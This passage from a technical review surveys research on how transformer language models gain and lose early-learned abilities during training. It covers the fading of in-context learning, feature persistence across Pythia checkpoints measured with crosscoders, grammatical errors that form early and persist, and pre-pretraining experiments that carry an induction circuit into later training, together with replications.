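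Stronger weight decay, similar to the remedy that worked on Omniglot, made little difference here. After ordinary training, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives formed clusters far from the random embeddings, so an unknown word gave the later layers an input unlike any they had learned to handle. In-context learning disappeared at about the time a probe could first identify parts of speech from the embeddings alone.

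### When memory comes first

In-context learning is not always the strategy that fades. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, compared an Omniglot task with one in which the network sees ten points from a wave, A sin(x + φ), and must predict its height at another point. They varied how quickly the correct answers changed during training and how reliable the examples in the prompt were. To see which strategy a network preferred, they gave it examples that contradicted the current training answers and computed

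S = E_w / (E_c + E_w)

where E_c is the network's error measured against the answer that the examples imply, and E_w is its error against the answer that training implies. A score of 1 means that the network relies entirely on the examples, and 0 that it relies entirely on its weights.

On Omniglot with fixed labels, networks began with in-context learning and moved towards memory. On waves that changed moderately during training, they began with memory and moved towards in-context learning. The researchers propose that the easier strategy to learn appears first. On Omniglot, a network needs many examples to memorise 1,623 labels, but attention can easily match two drawings. On the waves, storing one approximate wave is easy, while fitting a curve to the examples in the prompt takes a complicated circuit. To measure the difficulty of each strategy, the researchers trained networks on data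 that strongly favoured it and added up the loss over all of training. The measured difficulties matched the order in which the strategies appeared.

Making memorising easier changed the order. With 100 characters instead of 1,623, the Omniglot network relied on memory at first and later switched to in-context learning.

The switch on the wave task is less puzzling than the original fading, because stored answers go out of date when the waves keep changing. Ku and colleagues found that with perfectly reliable examples, in-context learning on Omniglot persisted even when the labels never changed, which seems to conflict with the 2023 experiments. But they trained on only 6.4 million sequences (50,000 steps of 128), and the hybrid took about 20 million to take over in the two-layer network of 2025, so their networks might have switched with longer training.

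### Fading without competing circuits

Competition over an induction circuit cannot explain every case. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same fading in a one-layer transformer that never forms induction heads. It attributes the fading to a trade-off between how well a solution fits the data and how complex it is.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) goes further and argues that the early solution can be a simpler version of the later one. In its task, each prompt contains examples of the form y = βx plus noise, and the network must predict y for a new x. The network isn't shown β, which is a list of numbers in the experiments. β stays the same within a prompt, and training uses only a limited set of β values. The network can either estimate β from the examples, which works for any value, or pick the training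 value that fits them best.

Suppose β is always −1 or 1 in training, the noise has variance 1, and the squares of the x values in a prompt add up to 4. Let s be the sum of the products xy. The best estimate of β is then tanh(s), an S-shaped curve that flattens out near −1 and 1. The best estimate that only multiplies s by a constant is s/5. This is also the best general solution when β is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

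If β is 1, s is about 4. The straight line gives 0.8 and the curve gives 0.999, so bending the line into the curve lowers the training loss. If β is 0.5, a value that never occurred in training, s is about 2. The line gives 0.4, which is close to the correct value, but the curve gives 0.96. A network that learns the line first and the bend later will therefore generalise at first and then seem to lose this ability, although it has only added to its early solution.

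Turnbull and Simon derived this order of learning for kernel machines, whose features are fixed in advance, so they cannot build circuits. They also tested it in 12-layer transformers trained on sets of 256 values of β. The sets had the same average and spread but differed in kurtosis, which, according to the theory, a network needs to memorise the values. When they removed the kurtosis, the network generalised throughout training, and when they reduced it, memorisation started later.

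On this account, the network reuses the early solution as part of the later one. However, the theory covers only this regression task, and the transformer test did not include an analysis of the model's internal circuits. In the two-layer Omniglot network, the first-layer heads changed what they attend to, so training removed part of the early mechanism as well as adding to it.

### Whether the faded strategy is erased

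The second layer of that network was not erased, because the hybrid still uses it. The first-layer heads themselves stopped copying from the previous token, so later weights were not merely suppressing that copying. It is not known how quickly the heads could start again. Neither of the two papers by Singh and colleagues measured how many steps a network whose in-context learning had faded would take to relearn it when the whole network was retrained on data that require it. Luo and colleagues did run such a test on their grammar network.

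The nearest equivalent for in-context learning is the experiment in which the finished second layer helped a new network to learn quickly. The faster learning does not necessarily depend on the layer having once been used for in-context learning. Singh and colleagues also took second layers from a network that was trained only on the hybrid task and had never learned in context. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training also helped, but later ones did not. The second layer from the ordinary run, in contrast, still helped when taken at the end of training. Its earlier role in in-context learning may have kept it usable, but the two networks had also trained on different data.

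A better control would be the network whose first-layer heads could not attend to the previous token, because it learned the hybrid from the ordinary data without ever learning in context. Researchers could lift that restriction, then use changing labels to retrain both this network and the one whose in-context learning faded. Any advantage the second network showed would come from what it had kept of its in-context learning.

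Some evidence suggests that a faded strategy can return. When Singh and colleagues added the usual layers between the attention layers and used five drawings per character instead of 20, in-context learning faded and then reappeared within the same training run. They did not establish whether the old circuit had survived or a new one had formed.

Anand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 large, an older language model, for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text, replacing about a tenth of the tokens with random embeddings at each step. Its accuracy on the "All X are Y" arguments with an unknown token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while its accuracy with familiar tokens barely changed, from 93.3% to 92.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text did not have this effect. Because the text was not chosen to teach such arguments, the model probably reused reasoning that it already applied to familiar tokens. The result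 looks like the recovery of a suppressed ability, but the fine-tuning may have taught GPT-2 to handle unknown words for the first time. The researchers had no comparison model that had never had the ability, and they had observed its early rise and fall in Pythia, not in GPT-2.

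## Features followed through language model pretraining

Researchers discovered the decline of in-context learning by testing for one ability throughout training. To learn what usually happens to early features, they have to follow thousands of them through an ordinary training run. Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. Each model has 154 public checkpoints, from the random starting weights to the final training step, 143,000.

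### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A language model's activity carries more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder separates the features by learning a large dictionary of directions and rebuilding each pattern of activity as a sum of a few of them. Researchers can fit a separate autoencoder to every checkpoint, but each dictionary has its own numbering, so they must then match features from one checkpoint to the next. A crosscoder avoids this matching by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once.

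Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. For each token x in a text, the crosscoder reads the activity at every checkpoint and computes a single activation fᵢ(x) for each feature i, which is zero for most features. It then rebuilds the activity at each checkpoint c from these shared activations:

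aᶜ(x) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢᶜ + bᶜ

Here dᵢᶜ is the decoder vector of feature i at checkpoint c, and bᶜ is a constant. Fitting minimises the error in the rebuilt activity plus a penalty on the size of each contribution, fᵢ(x)‖dᵢᶜ‖. If a feature is absent at a checkpoint, a long decoder vector there would increase both the error and the penalty, so fitting shrinks it towards zero. The vector's length, called the decoder norm, therefore shows how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

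To check this, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes at each checkpoint to detect when a feature was active. Probe error was lower where the decoder norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87.

The penalty can reduce a weak feature's decoder norm to zero, so a norm of zero does not prove that the feature is absent. Suppose a feature's true contribution at a checkpoint has length s, its activation is 1, and the penalty is λ times the decoder norm d. Fitting then minimises (s − d)² + λd, which gives d = s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of length 1 gets a norm of 0.9, but one of length 0.08 gets zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found this error when they compared a small language model with its chat version. Most of the features that seemed to exist only in the chat model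 were also present in the original. Keeping a fixed number of the largest contributions, with no penalty on their size, greatly reduced the problem. Ge and colleagues' penalty levels off for large contributions, so it shrinks strong features little, but it can still push weak ones towards zero.

### The turn near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues examined the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were already present in the random network. Their norms dropped and recovered around step 128, then gradually decayed. In a GPT-2 model that showed the same two-stage pattern, such features carried information about individual tokens. A random network can have such features because every token starts with its own random embedding. Most other features began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at various later points.

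The loss falls steeply before step 1,000, when few of these features exist. Ge and colleagues found that in this period the model learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. The new features formed once the loss was close to the lowest achievable with these statistics alone. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured the effective number of dimensions in the activity of Pythia and OLMo models. The number fell sharply at first, then grew two- to threefold as the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences. It later shrank again, but the match levelled off or fell only slightly. Later training therefore seems to add to the early statistics without discarding them.

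Around step 1,000, features also turned almost at right angles to their earlier directions. They then rotated slowly, and their final directions still resembled those they had just after the turn. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) also reports that directions keep drifting after features have acquired their meaning, and settle only late in training. A probe fitted to an early direction may therefore fail later even though the model still represents the same property.

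The sharp turn may be partly an artefact, since Ge and colleagues measured it on features that are only beginning to form around step 1,000. Before then, these features' decoder vectors are close to zero, and their directions may be mostly noise. Noise alone could produce a sharp turn, because two random directions in Pythia-160M's 768-dimensional activation space are almost always nearly at right angles.

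To see what happened to the features from the random network, Ge and colleagues estimated how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, and d̂ᵢ is dᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1, and two features with identical vectors score ½ each. The total fell and then rose around the turn, eventually reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. The researchers think training first moves the initial features closer together, which makes room for the new ones.

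### How long features last

Most of the features that formed during training were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Because 11 of the checkpoints come before step 1,000, a feature that first appears at step 1,000 can be present at no more than 21 of the 32, or 66%. Most features therefore lasted almost to the end.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, found much less persistence. They fitted separate sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, then matched features that were active on the same tokens. Features that responded more broadly were more likely to last. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 lasted to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

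The two methods probably err in opposite directions. Separate dictionaries can differ even when they describe the same activity, so a failed match may look like a feature's disappearance. A crosscoder uses the same activations at every checkpoint, which favours continuity, but it can also split one lasting feature into several. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to repeated text, each present during a different stretch of training. Larger dictionaries divided the repeated-text feature into more pieces, though after step 2,000 almost exactly one piece was present at any checkpoint. A single feature whose response changes slightly can therefore look like one feature replacing another.

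Stecher and colleagues identified about 50 long-lasting features in each model. Most were present by step 1,000, and about a third were already weakly active in the randomly initialized network. What these features responded to changed little after step 1,000, but their directions changed a great deal. The finished Pythia-160M could no longer use the features in their early form. Putting the step-1,000 directions back into it raised its loss by 0.96 nats, slightly more than the 0.90 from removing the features altogether.

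### Features that build on earlier ones

If later features depend on earlier ones, discarding the earlier ones would raise the model's loss, which would help explain why so many persist. Ge and colleagues looked for three kinds of feature in Pythia-6.9B. Previous-token features, which respond to the preceding token, appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features respond when a sequence of tokens repeats, and context-sensitive features respond throughout a particular kind of passage. Both kinds mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

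This order fits the induction circuit, whose second head depends on the first. But order alone is weak evidence of dependence, because simple features may just be quicker to learn. When Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, the more complex ones tended to peak later, with a correlation of 0.31. Blocking the earlier component is a better test of dependence. Doing so in Singh and colleagues' Omniglot network prevented in-context learning.

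Later features can also take over work from earlier ones. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model must match the verb to "teachers" and ignore "desk". In Pythia-160M, features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark phrases such as "near the desk" or detect where they end. As training went on, the largest contribution to the correct answer shifted among three of these later features. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports a similar pattern in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual components of a circuit changed, sometimes late in training, but the overall algorithm often stayed the same.

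### Present and used

A feature can remain present after it stops affecting the output. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured how much each feature contributed to choosing the right verb form. For a given beginning of a sentence, let

m = log p(wrong word) − log p(right word)

The feature's indirect effect is m with the feature set to zero, minus m with the feature intact. Suppose the right word is four times as likely as the wrong one when the feature is intact, but twice as likely when it is set to zero. Then m rises from −log 4 to −log 2, and the indirect effect is log 2, or about 0.69. Setting each feature to zero separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients.

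The relative indirect effect compares a feature's importance across checkpoints. For checkpoint c, it is

Rᶜ = |IEᶜ| / Σₖ|IEᵏ|

where IE is the indirect effect and the sum runs over all the checkpoints in the comparison. Effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at three checkpoints give relative effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and so do effects ten times smaller. The measure therefore shows when a feature mattered most, but not how much it mattered. It also ignores the sign, so a feature that helps early and does equal harm later scores the same at both points.

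Bayazit and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the middle layer of Pythia-1B, using checkpoints at which it had read 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Among the features they labelled were these:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", as a word or part of one | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
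| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features that detect particular tokens generally lost influence, while features that detect grammatical classes gained it. This change continued long after accuracy levelled off at about 4 billion tokens. The same trend appeared more slowly in OLMo-1B, an open model trained on 3 trillion tokens, where new features for classes such as plural job titles were still emerging late in training.

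The "man" feature had almost no influence at 4 billion tokens but regained it later. Its relative effects do not show whether it disappeared in between or remained in the model's activity without being used. Even a feature with no measured effect may still be present, because this crosscoder's penalty can hide weak features. Bayazit and colleagues did not retrain the model on the tasks that the faded detectors once helped with, so the results show that the detectors lost influence but not whether they were suppressed or erased.

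Stecher and colleagues' results illustrate that a model can retain features it barely depends on. Of the 51 long-lasting features in Pythia-160M, 32 had fairly clear meanings, such as word endings or words that introduce a new point. These 32 had lasted through most of training, yet removing them all together raised the finished model's loss by only 0.001 nats, perhaps because other components could serve the same function. Removing the other 19, many of which respond to broken characters and other fragments of text encoding, raised the loss by 0.91 nats, though this estimate is very uncertain.

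### Features shared between languages

Bayazit and colleagues also studied BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, after 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion tokens. Early in training, many grammatical features worked in only one language, such as one that detected the main verb only in English. Later the model relied more on features that responded to the same kind of word or construction in several languages, which the researchers describe as language-specific features merging into shared ones.

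They measured this by finding the ten features with the largest indirect effects for each language and counting how many each pair of languages shared. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 billion and 55 billion tokens, then rose substantially between 55 billion and 341 billion. The model therefore changed how it solved the task between the last two checkpoints, though its accuracy stayed about the same.

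Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages. Much of Hindi's overlap came from features for punctuation and brackets. Hindi verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, and the features that mattered most for the language carried more information about the object. A different script may also reduce the overlap.

The language-specific features may have become part of the shared ones, or they may have lost influence as the shared ones gained it. Some shared features were important from the start, so not every shared feature formed by merging separate ones. For example, a feature that responds to "chief" in English, "jefe" in Spanish and "chefe" in Portuguese already mattered at 6 billion tokens.

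### The output matrix learns on its own schedule

Measures based on a model's output can also date learning too late. A language model turns its final internal activity h into a score for each token v by multiplying it by that token's row w in the output matrix:

score(v) = h · wᵥ

Suppose h is (1, 1) after a plural subject and (1, −1) after a singular one. If the row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (1, 0), the model prefers "are" in both cases. If later training changes this difference to (0, 1), the model chooses the correct verb in both cases, although h has not changed.

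*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) reports such a delay in Pythia-6.9B. By step 512, a linear probe on the model's activations could identify almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model still chose between the two verb forms at chance. Output matrices from other intermediate checkpoints did no better on the same activations. The delay therefore wasn't due to the output matrix alone. The activations also had to change before any of these matrices could use the information.

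To follow the output matrix, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to its rows instead of to the model's activity. In all three Pythia models they studied, the matrix changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, around when Ge and colleagues saw new features form. By step 1,000, probes on the rows of Pythia-160M could tell apart 35 broad categories of word, such as animals.

What happened to early features in the output matrix varied by model. Nearly all the features in Pythia-6.9B persisted, while most of those in OLMo-2-7B emerged late. In Pythia-1B, 24% peaked early and then decayed, but that share fell to 0.02% when He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256. Most of the features the matrix lost therefore came from the random starting weights or the first few hundred steps.

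The researchers then trained small models of 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. The matrix's features typically peaked at step 64, but they peaked at step 32 when its learning rate was four times higher and at step 128 when it was four times lower. The faster matrix gave a large early advantage, but by the end of training all the models' losses were within 0.06 nats of one another. The timing of early learning had little lasting effect on overall performance here, although each model was trained only once and models with similar losses can still differ in particular abilities.

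### Grammatical errors that start early and stay

Early learning may matter more for particular abilities than for overall loss. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a model of about 125 million parameters on 100 million words and tested its grammar throughout training. They used BLiMP, which covers 67 grammatical contrasts with 1,000 pairs of sentences each. In each pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other breaks a rule. They compared the model's average perplexity on the two kinds of sentence. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model, so it should be lower for the grammatical sentences.

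They averaged the difference over the first 30% of saved checkpoints and again over the last 30%, which gave these counts:

| | Right late in training | Wrong late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right early in training | 34 | 0 |
| Wrong early in training | 9 | 24 |

The model did not go from right to wrong on any contrast, and it was still wrong at the end on most of those it got wrong at the start. Manna and colleagues conclude that grammatical preferences form early and that wrong ones are then hard to correct.

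Their explanation is that the model first learns which words tend to follow which, and that these word-pair statistics sometimes favour the ungrammatical sentence. "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical, while "Patrick is about to talk to" lacks an object. But in a large collection of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. The next word pair favours the grammatical sentence, since "to" follows "irritating" about three times as often as it follows "about". Together, the two pairs still favour the ungrammatical sentence by about 216 to 1. To favour the grammatical one, the model must assign the missing object a probability low enough to outweigh that advantage.

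Ge and colleagues found that Pythia first learns word frequencies and word pairs, which supports the first part of this explanation. Manna and colleagues judged by hand whether word pairs or short word sequences could explain their results. They set aside ten of the 24 persistent errors because the difference was too small or the test sentences were poorly matched. They judged that 12 of the remaining 14 fitted the hypothesis. The model had in fact corrected one of the 24 by the end. They also judged that word statistics favoured the right answer in all 30 usable contrasts that the model got right from the start. They planned a quantitative test with a word-pair model but had not yet reported one.

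Even if word pairs explain the errors, the model may still be able to discard what it learned early. "About" is much more common than "irritating" after "is" throughout training, so continuing to give it a higher probability lowers the loss. The model might have learned that the second sentence lacks an object and still give it the lower perplexity because its words are more common. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that word frequency shapes a model's embeddings throughout training, even after they come to reflect meaning and grammar.

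Longer training might also correct some of the errors. Manna and colleagues trained one small model from one random start. GPT-2, which had much more training, did better on the same test. Their listed settings raise the learning rate to its maximum over a warm-up of 32,000 steps, but their last checkpoint was at step 30,800. If both figures are right, the learning rate was still rising when training stopped.

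The researchers also did not change the early data to see whether the errors would disappear. One could train two models from the same starting weights, with fewer misleading word pairs in one model's data for the first few thousand steps and the same ordinary text for both afterward. Early learning would be the cause if only the model trained on unaltered data kept making the errors, whereas the statistics of ordinary text would be the cause if both models ended up making them.

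## A copying circuit that outlasts a change of vocabulary

Early learning can leave a language model with lasting errors, but later learning can also build on it. The clearest example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated passage by copying what came next the first time. A network can learn this circuit on one set of tokens and keep using it after researchers replace the whole vocabulary.

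The evidence comes from pre-pretraining, a short stage of training before ordinary pretraining, often on meaningless artificial data. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used strings of brackets. Their best results came from k-Shuffle Dyck, a language with k kinds of bracket. Every bracket that opens must close later, but different kinds may cross, as in "([{])}". To predict which brackets can close next, a model has to track those still open.

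Hu and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 1.63 billion tokens of web text. A second model, which first saw about 0.03 billion tokens of brackets, reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, about 33% fewer. In a smaller model, a first stage of random strings was worse than none, so the structure of the data mattered. Too many brackets also did harm, and 500 steps gave the best result. Repeating strings, such as "123123", did not help at any length. The researchers attribute this to the lack of nested structure and to transformers' difficulty learning to copy strings of any length.

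They also tested whether the later model still used what it had learned from brackets. After the bracket stage, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the model on text and disabled the other half. The model lost less performance, both in predicting text and in judging grammar, than when they disabled a random half. The heads that mattered most for brackets were therefore still important, but the test does not show what they did or whether their function had changed.

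### A first stage with a different vocabulary

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, identified one mechanism that carries over from one stage of training to the next. Their model had 127 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They first trained it on English, German or Turkish text, on brackets, or on English with every word replaced by its part of speech. They then replaced the embeddings, the output matrix and the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, and in every case trained the model on English. Only the layers between the embeddings and the output matrix could carry over anything from the first stage.

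After 10 million words of the second stage, the best English first stage lowered perplexity by 45% compared with a model that started from random weights. A first stage in German lowered it by 35% and one in Turkish by 37%, so most of the benefit did not depend on knowledge of English. A first stage on parts of speech lowered it by 20%, and one on brackets by 11%.

The researchers scored every head by its attention on repeated random tokens, the usual test for induction heads. In longer runs, the lead from pre-pretraining on English peaked at about 30%, while only the pre-pretrained model had induction heads. The lead shrank sharply between about 15 and 30 million words, as the baseline formed its own induction heads. The bracket model formed induction heads no earlier than the baseline, and its lead peaked before either had any, so that lead must have come from something else.

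The researchers then trained on English three times, starting each time from the same first-stage layers but with different embeddings, data order and tokenizers. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of positions where both runs had an induction head by the number where at least one did. They also compared the scores of all 144 heads.

| First stage | Overlap of induction heads | Correlation of head scores |
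|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Brackets | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Parts of speech | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| English | 0.83 | 0.97 |

Without a first stage, induction heads formed in entirely different places in the three runs, even though the runs began with identical random layers. After a first stage on English or parts of speech, the heads that all three runs shared were exactly those that had formed in that stage. Second-stage training had reused the existing circuit instead of building another.

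### Moving the circuit into another network

Fittschen and colleagues tested whether the circuit causes the lead, since matching positions do not prove that it does. They copied, or grafted, parts of the circuit from the English-trained model into an otherwise random one. In another test, they replaced the same parts of the English-trained model with new random weights, which they call re-drawing. They measured how much of the original gain remained after 30 million words of the second stage.

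| Parts changed | Gain after grafting | Gain after re-drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, the first layer | 14% | 30% |
| Two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 15% | 59% |
| Layer 0 and those six heads | 79% | 6% |
| Layer 0 and six random heads | 37% | 28% |

Grafting layer 0 and the six heads recovered most of the gain, and re-drawing their weights removed nearly all of it. The random heads came from the same layers as the circuit's heads, so the difference between 79% and 37% comes from what the heads had learned.

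The graft was still about a tenth of the weights between the embeddings and the output, and it might have contained hidden knowledge of language. The researchers therefore built the circuit by hand in a random network. They put its heads in the same positions and matched some statistics of the trained model, but copied none of its weights. The median perplexity after 30 million words was 70.5 with the hand-built circuit, 70.9 with the full first stage and 88.4 with neither. The share of the gain that it recovered was

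(88.4 − 70.5) / (88.4 − 70.9) = 102%

The hand-built weights were also about as large as ordinary random ones, so the benefit did not come from a better overall scale. The circuit's function was enough to explain the whole lead in this experiment.

### Why the heads need layer 0

Layer 0 alone recovers little of the gain, but the six heads barely work without it because the circuit's first step must find the previous token, whatever that token is. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one, and both normally depend on the tokens. To attend by position alone, the head needs a signal that is the same everywhere, which layer 0 provides by adding nearly the same vector at every position.

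The model encodes position by rotating pairs of numbers in the queries and keys, each pair at its own speed. If the query and key are otherwise constant, the attention score depends only on the distance Δ between them:

score(Δ) = Σ A_p cos(θ_pΔ − φ_p)

Here θ_p is the speed of pair p, A_p is its strength and φ_p is an adjustable angle. Setting φ_p equal to θ_p makes each pair's score highest at a distance of one token. For a pair with a speed of 1 and a strength of 1, the score is 1 at that distance and still 0.96 at seven tokens, because the pair has turned almost a full circle. A second pair with the same strength and a speed of 0.75 scores 1 and −0.21 at those distances. Together they score 2 for the previous token and only 0.75 for the more distant one. The hand-built circuit uses eight fast pairs this way, while slow pairs lower the score at every distance so that only the previous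 token stands out.

When Fittschen and colleagues removed the output of the feed-forward part of layer 0, one previous-token head's score fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and an induction head's fell from 0.70 to 0.03. When they instead replaced that output with its average, a single fixed vector, the scores were 1.00 and 0.80. The attention heads in layer 0 copy each token's identity so that later layers can match it. Without them, the previous-token head still worked, but the induction head scored only 0.22.

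The way layer 0 produces the constant may explain why it survives new embeddings. Each neuron takes two readings of its input, u and g, and multiplies u by g/(1 + e^(−g)). The product is positive when the readings have the same sign (0.73 if both are 1, 0.27 if both are −1) and negative when they have opposite signs. A neuron whose readings always agree in sign therefore has a positive average output, and one whose readings always disagree has a negative average. In the trained model, these averages add up across many neurons to a push in one direction. New embeddings change the individual readings, but the push remains as long as the readings tend to agree or disagree as before.

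### The lead fades while the circuit remains

The advantage from English almost disappeared with longer training. After 300 million words, perplexity was 33.2 for the baseline and 32.9 after an English first stage, a difference within the noise. A first stage of 100 million words of brackets gave 32.2, which was better than English in all three runs. This reversed the earlier ranking of the two, but only at that length of bracket training, since shorter ones ended between 33.0 and 33.5. Fittschen and colleagues did not identify what the brackets had taught the model.

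After 100 million words, the English-trained model still had its induction heads in their original positions. It lost its lead because the baseline had learned the same computation elsewhere. The loss of a performance lead is therefore poor evidence that training has removed an early representation. The circuit copies exact, short repetitions, so it explains only part of what early training can do.

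A very short first stage can make later learning worse. After a first stage of only 1 million words of English, German or Turkish, the model did better than the baseline for the first million words of the second stage, but worse at every larger amount up to 100 million. Its perplexity was 24% to 51% higher after 10 or 30 million second-stage words, and still 6% to 13% higher after 100 million. The researchers do not know why. One possibility is the learning rate, which they tuned separately for each length of first stage. The best rate for 1 million English words was four times the best rate for 100 million. Larger steps may have left the layers in a worse state, but nobody has tested this by varying the rate alone.

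### Cellular automata and formal logic

Other first stages have no obvious connection to repeated text. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on sequences of 12-by-12 grids, with each cell in one of ten states. At every time step, a small random neural network sets each cell's next state from the cell and its neighbours. Each sequence uses a different network, so the language model must work out the rule from earlier steps to predict later ones. After 164 million tokens of this training, models with up to 3 billion parameters reached about 4% to 9% lower perplexity on ordinary text than models that skipped it. The 3-billion-parameter model kept its advantage through 98 billion tokens.

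To find which parts of the pre-pretrained model produced the benefit, Lee and colleagues reset some of them to random weights before training the model on text or code. Resetting the attention layers hurt performance most. Keeping the feed-forward and normalisation layers made the result worse on web text and made almost no difference on code. The researchers suggest that attention learns general ways to find earlier information, while feed-forward layers also learn statistics specific to the grids.

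This agrees only partly with the reset experiment, where the circuit depended on one feed-forward layer. Lee and colleagues kept or reset all the feed-forward layers together, so keeping a useful constant in the first could also have kept harmful patterns in the others. They also found 22 times as many heads with signs of induction in networks trained on the automata as in random networks, but they tested only where the heads attended, not whether they copied anything. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also tests the transfer of attention and feed-forward layers separately, using data from simple algorithms. Fittschen and colleagues count it as part of the evidence that which layers are useful depends on the first-stage data.

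Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, pre-pretrained a model of 254 million parameters on formal proofs. Given the premises, the goal and the steps so far, the model had to produce the next step, such as deriving Q from "P implies Q" and P. They then replaced its embeddings and output matrix and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Its final perplexity was only 1% lower than the baseline's, and pre-pretraining on brackets instead of proofs did equally well. But on 17 tests of skills such as word formation and reading comprehension, the proof-trained model reached 80% average accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the baseline.

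The final scores on these tests were 87.4% after a first stage on logic, 80.3% after one on brackets and 77.3% without one. The choice of tests may exaggerate the benefit, since Cheng and colleagues kept only those on which at least one pre-pretrained model had reached 80%. The main comparison also used only one run per condition.

The logic stage reduced the number of effective dimensions in the model's internal activity, and the reduction lasted until the end of training. With about a third of its weights set to zero, the logic model still performed as well as the intact baseline. These results show that early training had a durable effect, but not that the model kept any procedure for logical proof. Unlike Fittschen and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues did not trace a circuit from the first stage to the second.

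### Replications

Pre-pretraining does not help reliably. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated the bracket experiment in six European languages with two tokenizers, three model sizes and three random seeds. For the smallest models, they tested 48 combinations of language, tokenizer and bracket type. All three runs improved in 20 combinations, all three got worse in six, and the results were mixed in the other 22. English did best, with consistent gains in seven of its eight combinations.

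If brackets had no effect and each run were an independent coin toss, about six combinations would show three gains and about six would show three losses. The 20 combinations with three gains therefore suggest a real average benefit, though some runs share a baseline and so are not fully independent. The tokenizer can also change the first task. Riazhskykh and colleagues represented brackets as numbers, which one tokenizer split into digits and the other did not. Gains were smaller on average when the numbers were split.

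*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) found that the way a model's weights are initialized can account for a reported gain. In a reproduction of one of the cellular automata experiments with a 400-million-parameter model, training on the automata first lowered perplexity by 5.4%. The original recipe drew the initial embeddings from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Reducing this to 0.02 improved the baseline by 9.0%, and the automata then gave no advantage.

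In other experiments, they tuned the starting weights for each method. When the first stage was added to the training on text, training on brackets and automata still helped models that saw only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not those that saw 1 billion. This matches the fading lead in Fittschen and colleagues' experiment. When the first stage took its computing time from the training on text, it never improved text prediction. Even repeating the same 100 million tokens of text was a better use of the time.

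The hand-built circuit shows that the copying result was not due to weight size alone. But a baseline with better starting weights might form its own circuit sooner and reduce the lead. Fittschen and colleagues did not test this.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found more lasting benefits in larger models. A model with 3 billion parameters that was first trained on brackets still scored 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points higher on a set of ten benchmarks after 100 billion tokens of text. In a shorter run, a model with 7 billion parameters gained 0.6 points on average. The researchers ran most settings only once and did not vary the starting weights. Stern and colleagues mainly measured how well models predict text, so the two papers do not directly contradict each other.

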